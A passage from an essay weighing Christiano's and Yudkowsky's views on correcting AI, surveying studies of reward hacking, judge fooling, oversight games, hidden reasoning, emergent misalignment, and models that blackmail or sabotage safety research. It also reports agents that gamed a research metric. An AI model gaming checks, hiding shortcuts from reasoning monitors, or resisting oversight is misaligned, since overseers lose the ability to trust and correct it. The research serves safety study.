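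Yudkowsky's defenders in the same discussion replied that he never denied that people would learn something, and that the dispute is about whether they will learn enough. Several commenters doubted that analogies could settle this question of degree. Space probes show that careful, well-informed people can still fail at something new, but not how often this will happen with AI. The success of Apollo 11 is as real an example as the loss of the Mars Observer. One commenter asked whether an AI that tries to take over faces the same difficulty, since it has never done so before either and can't rehearse in full without giving itself away. Another replied that a failed attempt might not stop later ones, in which case people would need to win every time.

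A third commenter described this as a control problem, in which a system is lost once it drifts off course faster than its controllers can bring it back. This fits the low-stakes bound well. Christiano's hope requires damage per decision and the delay before correction to stay small together as AIs become more capable, but a more capable agent can do more damage with each decision and can delay correction by hiding more of what it does.

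Correction can also remove warning signs. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano notes that societies may not respond to a risk that is expensive to address until they have had a clear warning. If developers are good at fixing small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve as a warning before a large one. Engineers had such a warning before the *Challenger* disaster, because they had seen damaged O-rings.

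### Faults that nobody sees

John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a single decisive moment. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he argues that people will probably survive if they can see what goes wrong with AI and fix it. Most of the danger therefore lies in the cases where they can't, and he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on those. This advice about priorities doesn't imply that such cases are likely.

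One of his examples is a man who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator he can build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. He never asked whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, so the AI never mentioned that they could. Testing the generator would have made it more reliable, but it would not have led him to ask about bombs.

Asking another AI what to look for may not help either. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches a stranger filter water through dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One adviser says the powder will explode; another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and testing their claims would require him to make explosives at home from a recipe he doesn't understand.

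In these cases, the delay makes the bound useless. Hugh may retrain Arthur every 100 decisions, but if a fault takes 100,000 decisions to become visible, then k for that fault is 100,000. If each mistake costs $10 and Arthur makes a million decisions, the bound is $1 billion, although the worst possible loss is only $10 million. For a fault that Hugh can't see, the bound provides no useful limit on losses, however often he retrains Arthur.

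Wentworth thinks that training on people's ratings is uniquely bad in this respect, because it fixes the faults that raters notice and rewards the ones they miss. He argues that this happens even with weak AIs, since people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, and training will reinforce those mistakes even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. He considers the objection that companies constantly reward their staff for hiding problems, yet humanity is still here. He answers that twentieth-century organisations weren't capable of wiping people out. This explains why we survived, but it also implies that most hidden faults have been survivable so far, and people found many of them in the end.

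*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a partial reply to Wentworth, considers a middle course in which developers start with a fairly powerful AI that usually accepts correction in familiar situations, and work carefully towards one that always does. Its author thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail. But the starting point resembles what developers have now, and if the approach worked, each version would help people correct the next one.

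### Losing a little at a time

People could also lose a great deal without any single ruinous decision. Suppose each of 10,000 decisions removes a ten-thousandth of whatever control people still have over their society. None of these decisions seems worth reversing, but together they leave people with about 37% of the control they started with. Christiano raised this possibility about his own low-stakes setting. Even with so many safeguards that nobody could change anything important quickly, the world could still deteriorate in thousands of small ways that no human understood.

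*What failure looks like*, the account that Hanson criticised, describes how this might happen. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because that can't be measured quickly. AI makes measurable goals much easier to achieve, so they gradually crowd out the rest. Police forces, for example, are under pressure to reduce reported crime, and can do so by discouraging people from reporting it.

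For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures, much as the website's designers could update their proxy. Christiano expects this to stop working as society becomes too complicated for people to understand without help. People would then need AI to choose the new measures, and they would have to judge that AI by something measurable too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee would no longer hold either, because it requires an overseer who knows at every update what she values most and how much of it is left.

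The result could be far below the baseline even though Christiano described this kind of failure years in advance. The failure also doesn't require any agent to be treacherous. An overseer who waited for an obvious disaster before stepping in might never see one. Christiano expects people really would get richer for a time, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

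## Experiments in which the overseer is weaker than the agent

To compare the two predictions, researchers need an agent more capable than its overseer and a reliable way to measure the quality of its work. This is hard to arrange with people, because anyone who can check the work reliably isn't a weak overseer. Most researchers therefore replace the human overseer with a small program or a flawed formula and withhold the right answers from it. They then make the agent or the overseer stronger and see whether the overseer's ratings diverge from the work's real value.

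The next three studies date from 2022 and 2023 and use models far weaker than today's, but researchers still borrow their designs.

### Pushing a reward model too far (2022)

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far developers can train a chatbot towards high ratings before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings) and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and used their scores as a proxy for that quality.

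They optimised the chatbot against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, much as Arthur picks the best-rated of 1,000 plans. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself so that it writes more answers of the kind that score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original, whose true score is set at zero. The true score R closely followed these curves:

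Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much real improvement the early optimisation brings, and β how fast that improvement runs out. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to zero at d = e<sup>α/β</sup>.

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out the true score for any number of answers. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it goes like this:

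| Answers compared | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| **1,000** | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| **60,000** | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| **1 billion** | 4.4 | 0.50 |
| **1 trillion** | 5.2 | −0.17 |

In the last row, the developers would have got a better result by leaving the chatbot unchanged. Gao and colleagues tested only up to 60,000 answers, but they had chosen the formula after seeing results up to 1,000, so its values between 1,000 and 60,000 were real predictions.

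Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training examples. The proxy learns to reward length, and this works until the answers are so long that more words add nothing. Independent bell-curve errors, like those in Hugh's ratings of 1,000 plans, can't explain the fall, because they only shrink the gains. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score held up for longer.

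After its peak, the true value falls gradually while the ratings keep rising, as Yudkowsky would expect, but developers can forecast roughly where the peak will be. A more capable agent didn't make the problem worse. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same d, with almost the same gap between proxy and true score. That comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

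The formula also gives a rough estimate of the gain from iterative correction. If developers train a fresh proxy at each of k equal stages, the final score should rise by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

Later researchers have found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula also includes the amount of preference data and accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. All of these studies treat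 a model's scores as the truth, so nobody would notice a fault that the model shared with the proxy.

### The car that never merged (2022)

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the overseer fixed and made the agent more capable. The overseer was a reward formula, and they wrote nine flawed versions for four simulations: road traffic, a Covid outbreak, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained neural networks on the flawed formulas, then scored the networks on the correct ones. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

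In one traffic simulation, a neural network drives cars that are trying to join a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward the network for a high average speed. Small networks merge the cars, which slows the other traffic a little, but larger networks stop them on the slip road and keep them there. The many cars already on the motorway then never have to brake, so the average speed rises even though the stopped cars don't reach their destinations.

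For five of the nine formulas, true reward fell as ability increased. In four of those five, it fell abruptly when the networks passed a certain size and switched to a different behavior. In the fifth, the insulin case, it fell gradually. The formula measured only the risk to the patient's health, and larger networks lowered that risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than some patients would choose to pay.

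Whether a switch was harmful sometimes depends on what Pan and colleagues decided to count. In the Covid simulation, larger networks brought in restrictions before the hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many public health officials would have welcomed this result, but it scored badly because the correct formula included a political cost, on the grounds that people may resent restrictions when they can't yet see the reason for them.

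The motorway result is the closest in these early studies to what Yudkowsky describes. An engineer who had watched only the small networks would have seen sensible merging and no sign of how the larger ones would behave. The result is closer to an unforeseen maximum than to a full context disaster, because the network doesn't represent anyone's wish for shorter journeys. However, Pan and colleagues were looking for problems and wrote bad formulas on purpose. At least one problem still surprised them, when some agents in the Atari game found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level and let them collect rewards for staying alive.

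Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents without the correct formula, by measuring how much each agent's actions differed from those of a small, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, which a coin toss would do 50% of the time. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tests, and one scored 45%.

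Gao's two chatbots differed in size only fivefold, so they could easily have missed a threshold of this kind.

### Weak teachers and strong students (2023)

Burns and his co-authors at OpenAI asked what a strong model learns from an overseer who often gets the answer wrong. It might learn the overseer's mistakes, or it might work out what the overseer was getting at. The experiment in Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, has three steps:

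1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it can do. This is the ceiling.

The result is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about 10 million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

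| Task | Gap recovered | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| **22 language tasks** | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| **Chess puzzles** | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| **Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer** | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

The students nearly always beat their teachers but fell short of the ceiling, so by this measure a weak overseer leads to underperformance. But the worst result was on reward modeling, the task that matters most here because developers go on to train agents against reward models of this kind. Burns and colleagues didn't train an agent that way, so they couldn't see whether it would merely underperform or would find the answers that the reward model overrates.

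The students did copy some mistakes. When a student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then dropped as it picked up the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, which is encouraging. But the students had learned from text written by people, not by small language models like their teachers, so they had little practice at imitating those teachers. A future model may find a human overseer's mistakes much easier to imitate.

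Burns and colleagues got better results on the language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. They also tried a chain in which each model teaches a slightly larger one, much as last year's version of an agent might check this year's. The chain helped with chess, made little difference to the language tasks and did not improve preference prediction.

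### Newer results on teachers and students

*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) repeats the experiment with image recognition and reports that the share of the gap recovered falls steadily as the gap widens. That matches the results on the chess puzzles but not the language tasks, so the effect of a wider gap seems to vary between tasks.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

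Weak overseers may still be a problem. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another promising one failed on code. Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of Sonnet 4's knowledge, and they had tried only one simple way of asking it.

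### Guards and Houdinis (2025)

Burns's students had nothing to gain by fooling their teachers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which a model called the Guard tries to keep control and another, called Houdini, tries to get past it. They gave each model a rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

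p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11. The paper then compares these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Game | What happens | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | One killer hides among five villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
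| **Debate** | Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one | Guard | 51.7% |
| **Backdoor Code** | Houdini hides a flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These percentages already assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which each Guard vets a slightly more capable model and that model becomes the next Guard. The chain fails if any link fails, so a chain of ten links that are each 95% reliable holds only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages from lines fitted to single games, without running any chains, and assumed that links fail independently.

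In three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseer's side more than the attacker's. This is reassuring if the overseer can be made smarter, but not if it stays 400 points behind. The exception, Backdoor Code, is less alarming than it first appears, because smarter attackers won more often only because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because the sabotage was harder to spot.

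The games measure how often an overseer loses to an agent instructed to beat it. They don't test whether an agent would turn against its overseer unprompted. Because a Guard either wins or loses, the results also can't distinguish a gradual loss from a sudden one.

### Fooling a bigger judge (2026)

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge when there is no answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school arithmetic problems, with a judge that saw each solution and classified its final answer as correct or incorrect. The table shows the smaller agent (0.5 billion parameters) before and after 150 training steps.

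| Judge | Agent's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters** | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| **Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion** | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| **Qwen2.5, 3 billion** | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| **Llama 3.1, 8 billion** | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| **Qwen2.5, 7 billion** | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Every judge in the table is larger than the agent. In a typical case, the larger agent, which has 1.5 billion parameters, has to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepts the answer.

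One theory is that a judge becomes easier to fool as the agent catches up with it. Wang tested this by comparing a judge about six times the size of its agent with one about five times the size of a larger agent. The theory predicts that the first judge would hold out at least as long, but its agent fooled it 3.5 times sooner. How badly a judge was fooled depended more on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones before training began. With only 12 pairings of judge and agent, though, Wang couldn't formally rule out a role for the gap between them. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it was about as good at arithmetic as the agent. Wang also cites a study by Kenton and colleagues in which the judge was weaker than the agent, and weakening it further made the cheating start sooner.

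So an overseer can reward bad work without being weaker than the agent, a possibility that neither Christiano's account nor Yudkowsky's emphasizes much. The agent under the OLMo judge ended up far worse at arithmetic than it was before training. The judges caused this, since training on the correct answers left the smaller agent's accuracy roughly unchanged and raised the larger one's by about 5 points. But the wrong answers were ordinary arithmetic mistakes, and accuracy fell gradually over many steps, without the kind of sudden change that Pan found in the motorway experiment.

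The agent's behavior at the start of training matters too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training runs in which a checking program accepts some bad answers, or "hacks". When the starting share of hacks was 0.5, the program accepted more and more answers while fewer and fewer were correct. With a starting share of 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose for as long as the researchers kept recording. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), how often an agent already stumbles on a flaw predicts which flaw it will exploit better than the judge's accuracy alone does. An overseer could therefore foresee some failures by sampling the agent's work before training and looking for mistakes that the judge accepts. This wouldn't help with something like plan C if the early agent never comes up with it.

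### Spotting flaws above one's own level

Christiano's argument is safest if overseers err mostly by rejecting good work. Model judges seem to lean the other way. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the three best judges made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many wrong answers they saw, but they clearly weren't the cautious overseers the argument relies on.

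A judge does worse on problems that it can't solve. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies models that reach the right answer to a hard science question by a shortcut, such as finding a number by trial and error when the question was meant to test analysis. Judges tended to miss the shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Checking each step didn't fix this, because a shortcut may contain no false step. A step-by-step checker passed 15% of the shortcut solutions and objected to 53% of the solutions that took no shortcut. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) similarly reports that models were less accurate judges on questions where they had failed to improve a flawed answer themselves.

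Paying for a better model doesn't necessarily help. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) compares an expensive judge with a cheap one on a programming task about overlapping time intervals. The expensive judge solved the task itself only once in three tries, and it praised a bug that came from the same misunderstanding as its own wrong answers. The cheap judge solved the task every time and was harder to fool. Making a judge write its own solution first helped on this task but backfired on another that neither judge could solve. Testing both judges cost less than 20 pence, so an overseer can check for these problems in advance.

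Hugh might have several judges vote, but the judges often make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that a panel of nine leading models carries only about two votes' worth of independent information.

People also have trouble overseeing agents, even when the work isn't too hard for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code, some of which had defects that caused no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't run the check that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They found many more defects on some tasks than on others, yet they were about equally confident on all tasks. An overseer in that position doesn't know when to look harder. This is a difficulty for Christiano, who relies on Hugh to notice when the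 shelves are full of the wrong books.

### Mistakes without a pattern

Some failures have nothing to do with a proxy. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into bias, which repeats, and variance, which changes between attempts. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has bias, and one that gives a different reading every time has variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but, if anything, more randomly on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents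 than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear right answers, however, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate where developers train a model on the wrong objective. Random errors don't automatically fit either side's prediction, because variance measures only how much the outcome changes between attempts, not how good it is or whether the overseer had considered it. A random error may waste an hour or delete a customer database, and a careful overseer may have planned for both.

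### What the researchers know and the agents can't do

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers had the right answers. Without them, Burns couldn't have calculated how much of the gap a student recovered, and Wang's experiment with the OLMo judge would have looked successful, because the judge's approval rose from 62% to 100% while the agent lost the ability to add. A real overseer sees only the approval, so she might discover such a failure much later, or never.

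The agents also had few actions available to them. Most of Burns's students chose between two labels, Wang's agents wrote a few lines of arithmetic, and Pan's car could only speed up or slow down. In such a setting, a smarter agent has few new options, and it can't interfere with its training or hide the results. If these experiments turn up few new kinds of failure, that is weak evidence that more capable agents with internet access won't find any. The gaps in ability are also small compared with the one that worries Yudkowsky. There is little industry experience to draw on either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using these methods to supervise stronger models in production.

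The agents with the most freedom were the nine copies of Claude that worked on the teacher-and-student problem. They could write their own programs, run experiments and share notes, and they cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues hadn't anticipated. The agents were supposed to get the student to learn from the teacher's labels. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do without the teacher. For the coding problems, the researchers had mixed solutions from many models so that no single style would reveal the answers, but the agents grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were mostly right.

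The agents also reran their methods with different random starting points and kept the luckiest results. The researchers considered limiting how often the agents could submit answers for scoring, but under any practical limit the agents used their submissions more carefully and kept cheating in the same ways. The cheating stopped only when the limit was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

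## Experiments on correcting behaviour and what follows

Christiano relies on overseers to notice and fix faults. This works only if each fix leaves fewer or milder faults. Several research groups have tested whether this happens by changing one behaviour of an AI system and checking what else changed.

### The ring trick

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. The program KataGo plays it far better than any human. Its goal is to win, which is also what its developer wants, so a flawed proxy can't explain its failures.

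Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. This one played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and while planning its moves it could check how the copy would reply.

The first attack exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. The attacker reached positions where it was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, but KataGo passed as if it had already won. The attacker then passed too, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers repaired KataGo by forbidding it to pass while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

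They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a stranger strategy, which is to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the neural network passes information round the ring without tracking where it began. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the group as very safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changes that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

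Programmers measure a Go program's look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the ring attack beat it in 97.3% of games. More look-ahead helped only a little. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

KataGo lost through incompetence, misjudging a shape that amateurs judge correctly. It wasn't pursuing a hidden goal or a clever plan that its developer would have disliked. The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to most amateurs, and novices can easily learn to defend against the ring. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, learned the technique, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

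The failure was also unanticipated. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, and its developer had already fixed other known blind spots. Wang and colleagues didn't know about this one until they had trained the attacker, and nobody knew that a player could exploit it consistently. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so people had little reason to look for it.

A lost game of Go does no harm, so this failure, like the goblins, is a mild surprise. But KataGo makes far fewer mistakes than an amateur and still had one that could lose it almost every game, which suggests that a much smarter agent may still make silly mistakes.

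### Nine rounds of repairs

In December 2022 Wu began repairing the fault. He spent several hours choosing positions that contained rings, and about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from them. By May 2023 the original attack lost all 400 games against a KataGo that used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a ring at the side of the board instead of the corner.

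In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences. They tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more rings. They ran nine rounds in which the attacker and the defender took turns training against each other. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, because Wu had suggested that KataGo's usual kind might cause the weakness.

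| Defence | Earlier attack's win rate afterwards | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **No early passing (2022)** | 0%, down from 99.9% | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| **Practice on rings, to May 2023** | 0%, down from 97.3% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| **More practice, to December 2023** | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| **A different kind of network** | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

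The programs differ in strength, so the last column doesn't show a trend. But in every row, the defended program almost never lost to the old attack, and a new attack then beat it often. Wu added some of the later attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May another retrained attacker was winning 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

Most of the new attacks were again rings, with different sizes, positions, or stones inside, and a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo had learned to avoid the rings it had seen without learning why rings were a problem. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that an outsider searches for the replacement fault and KataGo gains nothing from it.

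In one new kind of attack, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. That lets the attacker revive a dead group. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its inputs mark the moves the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched further ahead.

The repairs did make attacks take more computing power. Wang and colleagues used about 2,200 days of processor time on the original ring attack, and guessed that winning more than 90% of games against the repaired program might take about 10,000 more. After the nine rounds, a freshly trained attacker won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a safe Go program. Finding the attacks is the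 slow part, and in their nine rounds it took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

These results give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Faults the developers fixed stayed fixed, and the defender in each round could beat the attackers from all the earlier ones. But nine rounds didn't exhaust the variations, even in a game with simple rules and an exact definition of winning. The remaining faults hardly matter to somebody who only wants a practice partner, because rings seldom come up, and the low-stakes bound covers this kind of case. They do matter if an opponent can choose the situations the program faces, because the opponent will choose the rare ones.

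### A penalty on written reasoning

Correcting a language model can change what the overseer sees more than what the model does, whereas in Go everyone can see who won. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a shortcut that doesn't do the task. A developer who finds a model planning such a shortcut may want to penalise the plan.

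Google saw what this can do when a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the accident as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

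During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the suspicious features track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

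Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scorer could not see the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since models often hack more as they train on tasks with loopholes. The figures also don't show that the model was trying to hide anything, only that it used certain words less after training penalised them.

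This result is worse for Christiano than the Go experiments. Hugh can tolerate a fault that returns in a new form if he notices it. In the Google run, the correction weakened one of the main ways of noticing the fault, and nearly two thirds of the hacks were still visible only because the penalty hadn't taken full effect or had reached its limit. Google could tell whether hacks were gone or just harder to notice because it had a second measure, based on the solutions themselves.

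### Bad habits that spread

Developers often adjust a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a small set of examples. They expect a narrow set of examples to have a narrow effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

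Models in two comparison groups behaved normally. One group learned from secure code, and the other learned from the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code was the same, so the difference in behaviour had to come from what the code implied about the assistant writing it. One interpretation is that a model which learns to harm users without telling them takes on the sort of character who would do that, and so becomes generally malicious.

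Before publishing, the team checked whether other people would have predicted the results. They showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, one of the team, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. People usually judge how predictable a failure was after hearing about it, so a survey taken beforehand is much better evidence that this one was unanticipated.

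Emergent misalignment doesn't fit Yudkowsky's main argument very well, though. Praising Nazis didn't improve these models' training scores, since their training included no questions about Nazis. The result is closer to Christiano's own doubts about how training carries over to new situations.

Later studies found the effect with several kinds of training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models, each trained on narrow examples about medicine, finance or sport, gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on prompts outside those subjects. The examples may not need to be harmful. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports an experiment in which a model learned unusual aesthetic tastes. Of its 918 coherent answers to general questions, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.5% for a second model,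 which learned scatological tastes. Another team had measured 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

An overseer could interpret those numbers in two ways. Harmless but odd training may damage a model's behaviour as much as malicious training, in which case removing the malicious examples isn't enough, or the usual test may count too much as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) supports some caution about the test, because the misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions. Two models can have the same overall rate but misbehave in quite different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

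The same study compared eight models on thirteen sets of training examples and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how badly it was affected. On Yudkowsky's view, harmful surprises in general should get worse as models grow. Emergent misalignment did surprise people, but there is no sign yet that it gets worse with size.

Emergent misalignment may also become easier to foresee. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training. They could use it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer who could do this reliably would know where to look for misalignment before training caused it. Even without such predictions, developers can now write tests for emergent misalignment, which they couldn't do at the beginning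 of 2025.

### Telling a model that it may cheat

Betley's models learned from examples that researchers had written to be bad. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that something similar can happen when a model discovers bad behaviour through trial and reward. Their models learned to hack coding tasks and then began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research.

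In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at two ways to cheat: ending the program before any test ran, or recognising each test and printing the answer needed to pass. In most runs, the model learned to cheat almost every time.

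Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model is an assistant at a trading firm. It learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. In another, the firm is about to install a monitor that can detect misalignment inside the model, and the model has information it could use for blackmail. Models that had learned to cheat on the tests behaved worse across these and other scenarios, while models from runs in which the cheating never took hold did not.

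Two remedies worked, and the obvious one was to close the loopholes. Models trained on tasks they couldn't cheat on didn't become more misaligned. But developers can only close the loopholes they know about, and a capable agent may know of more, as the agents that worked on the teacher-and-student problem showed.

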